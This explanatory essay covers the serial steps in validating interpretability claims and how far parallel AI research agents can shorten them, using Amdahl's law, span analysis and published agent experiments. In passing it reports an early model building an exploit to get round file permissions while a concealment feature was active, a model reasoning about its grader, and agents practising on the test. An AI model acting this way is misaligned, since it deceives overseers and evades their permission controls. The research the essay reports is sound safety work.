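# Serial steps in interpretability validation that parallel AI research agents cannot compress

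## What has to happen before an interpretability claim counts as validated?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. A large language model uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a prediction of the next word in a text. Training sets the weights automatically, so even a model's developers can't tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers look for parts of the calculation whose job they can describe. An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a model represents or does, specific enough for an experiment to contradict it.

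Validation of an interpretability claim consists of the tests, review and replication it goes through before other people rely on it. It matters most when the claim informs a decision, such as whether to release a model that seems to hide things from its users. AI agents now do some of the testing, and a laboratory can run many of them at once. How much time this saves depends on what the steps are and which of them have to happen in sequence.

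### Activations and dictionaries

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word. A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself. Much current work assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each a fixed pattern across the whole list, and that some directions correspond to things a person could name. A feature is one such direction together with its strength in the activation. A dictionary is a learned set of directions.

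The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of ready-made dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, give the standard form. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder finds the approximation

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

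where the $d_i$ are the directions in the dictionary, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ (zero or positive) and $b$ is a constant. $M$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Training pushes down the sum of two costs, the squared error of the approximation and a penalty $\lambda$ for every $f_i$ that isn't zero, so the dictionary has to rebuild each activation from few directions.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary holds three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $b = 0$. The encoder, which is the first half of the autoencoder, scores $x$ against each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 3, 4 and 5. It then sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. With a threshold of 4.5, only the 5 remains, and $5 d_3 = (3, 4)$ rebuilds the activation exactly. The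 combination $3d_1 + 4d_2$ would rebuild it too, but it uses two features and so incurs the penalty twice. If $d_3$ is active mainly in texts where somebody hides something, it becomes a candidate for the label "concealment".

A transcoder similarly learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's sub-layers from that sub-layer's input, using a few active features.

### One claim, from checkpoint to replication

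Suppose someone claims that a feature is active when the model conceals information. Anthropic reported a real case like this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active while an early version wrote the line that triggered an exploit it had built to get around its file permissions. Validating a claim like this involves eight steps, though published projects skip some and reorder others.

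Validation starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, because every interpretability claim is about a particular checkpoint. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training (the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), ran its analyses on several early versions, and warned that the behaviour it described might not fully represent the final model. The warning matters because Anthropic also found that the same feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of post-training.

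Once researchers have a checkpoint, they run it over a large body of text and record the activations at the layers they want to study. The choice of text limits what later steps can find. For example, if concealment rarely occurs in the text, a dictionary trained on those activations will probably have no direction for it. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues recorded activations on the models' own replies to collections of user prompts.

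Dictionary training turns the recorded activations into a list of unnamed directions, which may lack the one that matters. In one Mythos Preview episode, a different method, which translates activations into sentences, found signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would mark it, but Anthropic found no corresponding feature. It suspected that the autoencoder had limitations and might be too small. Researchers who find such a gap may have to go back and train a larger dictionary.

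Next somebody has to find the feature among many thousands and name it. McDougall and colleagues automated the naming with a language model, which reads passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't, then writes an explanation. The explanation's score is how well the model can use it to pick out the active passages from a shuffled list. An explanation that passes predicts when the feature is active in texts of that kind, but it remains a hypothesis about what the feature does. Barez also points out, in the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, that some directions in a dictionary have no interpretable meaning.

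*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to when the feature activates. Language models played a social deduction game in which lying about one's role is the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, yet features whose automatic labels seemed relevant, such as "deception and betrayal", stayed inactive in most of the lies examined. The results are preliminary, and some models played only a handful of games.

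Testing a label requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. One common form is activation patching, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes as replacing a component's output with its value on a different input and measuring how the model's answer shifts. Another is steering, which adds or subtracts a feature's direction while the model writes. For the concealment claim, the prediction might be that turning the feature down makes the model disclose more, while turning down a random feature does not. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a model that generates DNA. Steering with a feature for helical protein structure raised the predicted helical share from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering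 with a random feature gave 43.2%.

Steering a feature at one strength in one direction doesn't establish what the feature does, because the effect often doesn't match the label. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned deception-labelled features all the way down in Llama 3.3 70B, the model kept lying about its role, although turning down a banana feature in the same way did stop it from mentioning bananas. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for credentials less because it more often refused the task outright. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but this time because the model never pursued the idea.

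Interventions on the real model can't show how often the whole procedure goes wrong, because nobody knows the right answer there. Researchers can check this on a testbed, a model or task whose makers know the right explanation in advance, such as a model they have trained to hold back one particular fact. If the procedure fails to find the concealment feature in the testbed, its finding on the real model deserves less confidence. However, the makers may be wrong about the answer. Haklay and colleagues scored an agent against explanations from published papers and found that one explanation, which labels a component a "previous-token head", fitted only 42% of the 150 examples they checked. The language model behind their agent had also memorised at least one set of published answers. A team can build a testbed before it has any claim to test, so this step need not delay the others if the team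 starts early enough.

Then people review the claim. They read the evidence, look at examples and ask for any missing controls. When Anthropic monitored transcripts from post-training, software flagged the suspicious ones, a pipeline running on its Claude models grouped and filtered them, and people read the most concerning groups. In most accounts the last step is replication, in which other researchers repeat the work from a different random start, on different text or on another model. Wang and colleagues first located what they call belief heads, components that govern how a model handles people's mistaken beliefs, in a small open model, Pythia-1B. They then found such heads in the larger Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo, a separate family, which extended the claim beyond one model.

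### What makes each step slow

Agents can do some of this work in parallel, such as labeling a thousand features at the same time or running interventions on new prompts, each of which is independent of the rest. Training an autoencoder can't be divided this way, because each small update starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips can speed up an update, but the updates still have to run in order. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 updates, and every run had to go through all of them. They also started their chat-model dictionaries from finished base-model ones, which makes the second run faster but means it can't start until the first is done.

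Some delays come from waiting for an outside event, which a team cannot speed up with more computation. A training checkpoint does not exist until the run reaches that point, and outsiders get it only if the developer releases it. Wang and colleagues could trace how belief heads form during training only in models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published weights from throughout the run.

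The remaining delay comes from a shortage of qualified human reviewers. Ten reviewers can check ten claims at once, but adding agents doesn't add reviewers, so review takes about as long however many agents are deployed.

| Step | What it hands on | What mainly slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the checkpoint | Fixed weights to study | Outside event |
| Collect activations | Recorded activations | Divisible work |
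| Train the dictionary | Directions without names | Sequential computation |
| Find and label the feature | A hypothesis about one feature | Divisible work |
| Intervene | Causal evidence in one checkpoint | Divisible work, in successive rounds |
| Test the method on a testbed | An error rate for the method | Sequential computation and human design while building; divisible afterwards |
| Review | An accepted claim, or objections | Human attention |
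| Replicate | The same finding from other starts or models | Divisible work, plus any new dictionary or checkpoint it needs |

### What automated researchers already do

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. The best-documented examples come from outside interpretability. An entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes such agents studying how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran five agents in parallel on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning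 them, so Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any results.

Agents now carry out the middle steps of validating an interpretability claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes HyVE, an agent that states a hypothesis about a model component, writes down which result would support or refute it, and then writes and runs the intervention code. If the evidence goes against the hypothesis, the agent starts on a new one. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built works similarly. A researcher gives it a task and a list of the components involved, and it averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Agents can study many components at once, but each round uses the results of the round before, so the work on each component still includes a short series of steps that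 must run in order.

Mechanist, built by Wang and colleagues, goes furthest. Its agents form hypotheses, run experiments, check whether the conclusions survive a change of method, data or model, and revise them. The team also had it reproduce 16 papers, mostly on interpretability, given only the claim in each. Three human experts scored it between 83% and 92% on four aspects of experimental practice, higher than two other agent systems. These results are good evidence that agents can carry out interventions and a fair part of replication, but weaker evidence about the first and last steps of validation, because people still set the research goals and the criteria for success, the belief study used checkpoints already published by other groups, and for the DNA model Mechanist searched an existing dictionary.

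Agents can therefore do much of the collecting, labelling and intervening for the concealment claim, and this work finishes sooner as a laboratory adds more of them. Adding agents does not shorten the time needed for the checkpoint, the ordered updates of dictionary training or the reviewers' work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, limits the overall speedup based on how long the chain would still take if the divisible work took no time. Calculating that limit requires measuring how long the steps take.

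## How do serial steps limit what parallel agents can achieve?

Suppose one agent would take 100 days to finish a project. 95 of those days are work that can be split evenly among any number of agents, and the other 5 are steps that more agents can't shorten. With ten agents, the divisible work takes 9.5 days, so the project takes 14.5 days and finishes 6.9 times faster. With a hundred agents, it takes 5.95 days, which is 16.8 times faster. The project can't take less than 5 days with any number of agents, so the speedup can't exceed 20 times.

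Amdahl's law is the general form of this sum. Let the single agent's time be 1, let $p$ be the share of it that divides, and let $N$ be the number of agents. The serial steps still take $1-p$ and the divisible work takes $p/N$. The speedup is the old duration over the new one:

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

As $N$ grows, $p/N$ shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches $1/(1-p)$.

| Share that divides, $p$ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling |
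|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

With ten agents, the speedup is not much greater if 99% of the work can be done in parallel than if 95% can. With a thousand agents, it is almost five times greater, so a laboratory with many agents has to know quite precisely how much of its work must be done serially.

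Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building computers from many linked processors. His paper contains no equation. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs managed data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, which limits the system to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. In the formula, for example, doubling the speed of the serial steps raises the ceiling at $p = 0.95$ from 20 to 40, which adding agents cannot do.

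### Doing more in the same time

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988), a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, reported speedups that seemed to exceed the limit set by Amdahl's law. Three physics simulations with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on a 1,024-processor machine than on one processor. Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of about 200 times at a serial share of 0.4% and about 110 times at 0.8%.

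Gustafson's explanation was that people don't use a bigger machine to solve the same problem sooner. They use a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take as long as before. The divisible work grows with the machine, while loading the program and reading data take about as long as they did. So he measured the serial share $s'$ on the parallel machine and asked how long one processor would need for the enlarged job. The answer is $s' + N(1-s')$, which he rearranged into a "scaled speedup" of

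$$N + (1-N)\,s'$$

For 1,024 processors and $s' = 0.004$ this gives 1,020.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are consistent with each other. Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that they are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding both. Gustafson's own example supports this. His enlarged job is so big that its serial part would take only about four millionths of the single-processor time, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020.

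Gustafson's reply holds when the aim is coverage. A team that used to test a hundred features of an existing dictionary can test ten thousand in the same time by using a hundred times as many agents. The reply doesn't help a team that needs a verdict on one claim before a model's release, because the work of testing that claim doesn't grow with the number of agents.

Even coverage grows more slowly than the work put into it. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) distinguishes the amount of work from the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times as many processors can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time. Testing how pairs of features interact is a milder case. A thousand features form about half a million pairs, and doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

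### The longest chain

Amdahl's law makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for research. It assumes that the time for divisible work can keep shrinking as agents are added, although a single experiment has a minimum duration. It also assumes that all serial steps run one after another, although some could run at the same time. Training two dictionaries for five days each counts as ten days of serial computation, but it can be done in five days if neither depends on the other.

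Computer scientists handle both problems by measuring two quantities. The work, $T_1$, is the time one agent would need for everything. The span, $T_\infty$, is the length of the critical path, which is the time the project would take with unlimited agents. The duration with $N$ agents then satisfies

$$T_N \ge \max(T_1/N,\; T_\infty)$$

because $N$ agents can't do more than $N$ days' work in a day, and no agent can start a step before the result it depends on exists.

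Suppose a team needs two days to prepare data, then runs 40 independent tests of a day each, then does three day-long rounds of follow-up, each depending on the one before. The work totals 45 days, and the span, the shortest time the project can take with any number of agents, is 6 days. Ten agents take 9 days, because the 40 tests occupy them for four. Forty agents take 6 days, and adding more doesn't shorten the project. The maximum speedup is 7.5 times, lower than the 9 times Amdahl's law would give for 5 serial days in 45, because no test takes less than a day.

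The project's duration also has an upper bound of $T_1/N + T_\infty$, provided no agent stands idle while a task is ready. All the agents can be busy at once for at most $T_1/N$. Whenever some are idle, every ready task is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can go on for at most $T_\infty$. Once a laboratory has enough agents to bring $T_1/N$ well below the span, adding more saves little further time.

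Two projects can have the same work and very different spans. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the easy ones, because a solver can fill many of their blanks independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others. They also warn that a problem that is serial in general may have particular instances with a parallel shortcut, and that a coarser version of it may need far fewer sequential steps and still be useful. Span therefore depends on how a team answers a question, and the team can sometimes shorten it by changing its method or by starting something early, such as a testbed.

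### Queues

Work and span describe a single project. When a laboratory validates claims continuously, its slowest stage limits how many it can validate each week. If agents finish 50 claims a week but reviewers can check only 10, the laboratory validates at most 10.

Faster agents don't change that figure, but they lengthen the queue. If agents produce 50 claims a week and reviewers clear 10, the backlog grows by 40 a week. After four weeks, 160 claims are waiting, and a new claim will wait 16 weeks for review. If the agents had produced 100 a week, it would wait 36 weeks. In general, if $a$ claims arrive each week and reviewers clear $c$, a claim that arrives after $t$ weeks waits $(a-c)t/c$ weeks.

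A schedule for a single claim would not show the review queue, because checking one claim may take a reviewer only an afternoon. The laboratory can move an urgent claim ahead in the queue, but this delays the claims it passes. It can also reject weak claims before a person sees them, which lowers $a$ without adding reviewers. Producing more claims, as Gustafson recommends in his reply, raises $a$.

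### Trammell's parallelization technology

Amdahl's law takes the serial share as given. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, asks what determines how much research can run in parallel, and whether that improves as fast as the supply of researchers. Trammell starts from a difference between goods and ideas. Doubling the inputs at least doubles the output of goods, because a factory can repeat the same process, but two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more than one. Additional researchers help only as far as someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

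The usual growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell finds that implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test in parallel. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and treats them as a separate input to research. The effective amount of research effort is set by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it all at once.

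Trammell sees two separate bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them takes a technological advance such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million agents are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with identical weights and share code and logs without a training period. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from this, followed by a ceiling that further research has to raise.

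What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, it never holds anything up, and the conventional models give the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

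He doesn't say which of these will happen. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that automation could help in other ways, for instance if each copy gets smarter. Copies of one model currently share their biases, which he considers a severe limitation, though he expects fine-tuning to make them more diverse eventually. To measure the ceiling, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

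His argument is theoretical and concerns the growth of technology over years. A single validation project runs for days or months with existing tools, so the parallelization ceiling is fixed for its duration. But serial depth carries over directly. It is the span of the experiment, which better coordination among agents will not shorten.

### The dispute over AI 2027

One public argument over Amdahl's law and AI research concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI progress about 25-fold once they can do the best human researcher's job, then 250-fold, and eventually about 2,000-fold.

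Under Amdahl's law, such large speedups are possible only if AI can accelerate almost all of the work. For a speedup of 25, everything that AI can't speed up must fit into 4% of the original time, or about fifteen days in a year. For 250 it must fit into a day and a half, and for 2,000 into a little over four hours. Critics doubted that AI research has so little slow work. Besides running experiments, it includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and judging a model's output on tasks that have no clear right answer.

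Defenders replied that the scenario's AI researcher can, by definition, do whatever the best human researcher does, so no human-only task remains to delay the rest. Under that definition, the objection becomes a doubt about how soon such an AI will exist and a question about the computing that experiments need. But the definition doesn't remove human review of interpretability claims. A laboratory may want a person to check a claim about concealment even when an AI could do it, because the laboratory doesn't yet trust the AI.

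In economists' models, growth depends on how quickly the human-only share of tasks, $1-p$ in Amdahl's terms, shrinks as $N$ rises. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), productivity rises fast on automated tasks, but growth slows if the human-only share shrinks too slowly, because people become the limiting factor. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

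### Faster thinking as well as more copies

In Amdahl's law, $N$ is the number of workers, all working at the same speed. AI agents may also be faster than people, which would shorten the serial steps too, as long as those steps consist of thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a scenario in which 30 copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. Together they do 900 times as much thinking as the employee, and they also finish serial thinking faster, which 900 copies at human speed would not.

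To see the difference, split a project's duration by what the time goes on. Let $W$ be computation and waiting, $H$ human time, $a$ the thinking that has to happen in sequence and $b$ the thinking that divides. With $N$ copies that think $k$ times as fast,

$$T = W + H + \frac{a}{k} + \frac{b}{kN}$$

A 100-day project might have 10 days of sequential thinking, 80 days of divisible thinking, 10 days of computation and no human step. With 900 copies at human speed, it takes 20.1 days, a speedup of 5. With 30 copies at 30 times human speed, it takes 10.4 days, a speedup of 9.6. Without the computation, the faster copies would finish in less than half a day, a speedup of over 200. Faster thinking can overcome the limit set by Amdahl's law where thinking is the slow part, but it does not shorten $W$ or $H$.

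*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies to argue that automation could greatly speed up AI research. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than the median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers as good as the best hundred in the world, and 50 years, to represent thinking 50 times as fast. All three get the same total computing. Most people would expect SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, and the essay puts the gap at ten times or more. It argues that if having fewer, slower researchers slows progress that much, having more, faster ones should speed it up by about as much. It therefore estimates that AutomatedCorp would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

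Two details weaken this as an answer for serial computation. The essay excludes AutomatedCorp's ability to use its 50 years for longer training runs, since a real company would have to fit those runs into one year by using more chips. It also already assumes sharply diminishing returns from adding researchers. It applies an exponent of about 0.3 to the increase from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers, so 50 times the people produce only about 3.2 times the output. Most of the estimated gain therefore has to come from speed and quality.

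### Can labour stand in for experiments?

The other replies concern $W$ itself. If agents with plenty of time to think could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, there would be less computation to wait for. Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research with equal weights on the two inputs:

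$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is thinking, and all three equal 1 today. $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, unlimited thinking can raise $Y$ only to $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$.

| $\rho$ | Highest pace with compute fixed |
|---|---|
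| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

At $\rho = -1$ the formula becomes $1/(0.5 + 0.5/L)$, which is Amdahl's law with half the work divisible. Here thinking and computing do separate parts of the job, and neither can substitute for the other. The dispute is about whether AI research is close to this case.

Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 for $\rho$ from a study of US manufacturing, which implies a maximum speedup of about sixfold. The essay gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero. Economists estimate $\rho$ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an influx of AI researchers would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those data cover more workers, but hardly smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips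 can run more of them. The essay settles on a range of −0.2 to 0, with a 10–40% chance that compute bottlenecks fail to stop a very rapid software-driven takeoff, though these are quick guesses. A commenter objected that the formula treats today's mix of compute and labour as the natural starting point. If only one slow researcher worked on AI, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up progress only about fourfold.

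Others think the scarce resource is experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The essay argues that progress hasn't slowed over ten years, even though the world can run fewer such experiments because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. But some discoveries may need large-scale experiments. Learning from human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models this method is known to help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody has established whether they do.

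Choosing experiments better saves computation in a different way, by removing runs from the chain. If a researcher needs ten attempts in sequence to find a method that works, and a better judge of ideas needs five, the computing part of the critical path halves. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at this kind of judgement, estimates that progress per unit of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index of general AI capability. In simulations, replacing an earlier assumption of about 8 points with this figure raised the chance of a self-reinforcing acceleration from improved judgement alone from 51% to 88%. This result assumes that the recent rate will continue. Critics of *AI 2027* expect good judgement to arrive well after skill at running experiments, while its defenders expect a shorter gap.

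### What five researchers said about experiment compute

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a scenario with 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. It asked each how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how much faster AI progress would go overall. In the scenario, the copies ran on separate compute, so they did not reduce the compute for experiments, which kept growing at its recent rate.

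| Researcher | One past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 60 years' in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in under 4 months; 10 years' in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

Most of the five respondents named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Forethought summarizes their answers as an overall speedup of 2 to 20 times. Under Amdahl's law with 900 workers, a speedup of 20 means that about 5% of the work can't be sped up by more thinking, and a speedup of 2 means that about half can't. That range is very wide given that all five do similar work.

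The researchers disagreed just as widely about how far thinking could get around the constraint. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to a factor of ten, and their estimates of the savings from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to a factor of five. Several explained that agents would speed up small experiments the most, because these are limited mainly by how fast people write code. Bugs cause little delay in large experiments because teams have already tried them at smaller scale. One researcher said that agent copies might end up "all having to review each other's pull requests" (proposed code changes), which could slow the whole project.

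These are guesses by a handful of people whom Forethought reached through its own contacts and describes as likely to expect fast progress. They answered before AI agents did much research, and they were discussing how to make models more capable rather than how to test claims about them. Their guesses are still useful because people who run these experiments mostly said that, even with almost unlimited thinking, they would be waiting for computers.

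### What the replies do for a validation project

For interpretability, it matters which part of the duration each reply shortens.

| Reply to Amdahl's law | Sequential computation | Waiting for a checkpoint | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies think faster | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Agents take on a larger problem | Spreads one run's cost over more claims | No effect | Lengthens the queue |
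| Thinking replaces experiments | Shortens it if a smaller run gives the same answer | No effect | No effect |
| Better choice of experiments | Removes failed runs; the others take as long as before | No effect | Fewer weak claims to read |

Faster thinking will speed up forming hypotheses, writing code and analyzing results. It will also speed up the short sequence of rounds in which an agent tests a component, but only to the extent that each round consists of reasoning. When a round has to wait for a model to run, its length depends on the computer.

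Replacing large experiments with small ones is harder in validation than in the research the interviews covered. Someone looking for a better training method can try it on a small model and hope it carries over. In validation, a result from a smaller model is evidence about that model, and the claim still needs testing on the checkpoint it describes. Better judgement can save a team from repeatedly training the wrong dictionary, but the team still has to run the control experiments and replications needed to validate a correct guess.

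Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much AI research is held back by steps that simply take time. The biggest such step they identify is training runs, which can last three months or more. They suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its main training, or reach the same capability with less training, but it is unclear how far either approach can go. Either could also produce new checkpoints more often, giving interpretability researchers more sets of weights to study.

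## How much have parallel research agents sped up this kind of work so far?

The best measurements come from two Anthropic experiments in which teams of agents searched for better ways to train models. Neither involved validating an interpretability claim. The problems they studied also suited parallel agents unusually well, so the results probably overstate what agents could do for the concealment claim.

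### Nine agents on one problem

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from labels supplied by a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model would achieve with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% scores 0.75.

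In Wen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, sent predictions to a server that returned a score, and shared its findings and code with the others. Together they worked 800 hours, which would take one agent 33 days, so the team may have finished almost seven times sooner. This is an estimate, because the study compared teams of nine only with other teams of nine. A lone agent might need fewer hours because it wouldn't duplicate anyone's work, or more because it couldn't learn from others.

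The gain over the two authors isn't a clean measure of speed either, because the authors tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly. The five days don't include the time needed to find out which tasks and models a method works on.

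Agents made much more progress when they started from different places. Each agent on one team received a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents on another team received none and soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat under 0.7. Teams of the same size therefore achieved quite different results depending on how much their agents duplicated one another's work, which is the coordination problem Trammell describes.

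### Five agents on each of ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce the misbehaviour in a small open model. The ten kinds were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

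Before a team started, four other agents surveyed the literature. Each of the team's five agents then worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and getting a score from a separate program. The five posted their scores to a shared leaderboard. Before each training run, a monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so the agent relied on a file of notes about what it had tried.

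The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program computed how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the distance to 1.0. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

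Each team scored roughly 150 methods, or about 30 per agent. Five agents can do at most 240 hours of work in 48 hours, so each attempt took about 1.6 hours or less on average, including half an hour of training. More agents would have allowed more attempts at once without shortening each attempt.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the misbehaviour when another AI improvised conversations to provoke it. The evidence that the methods preserved general ability is weaker, because the check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points on a benchmark, and instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases.

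For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose training methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

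Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents repeatedly revised their ideas after seeing scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both kept the model's abilities intact and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the human ideas. The experiment shows how soon agents overtake an untested idea, but not how fast a researcher with the same GPUs and feedback would have been.

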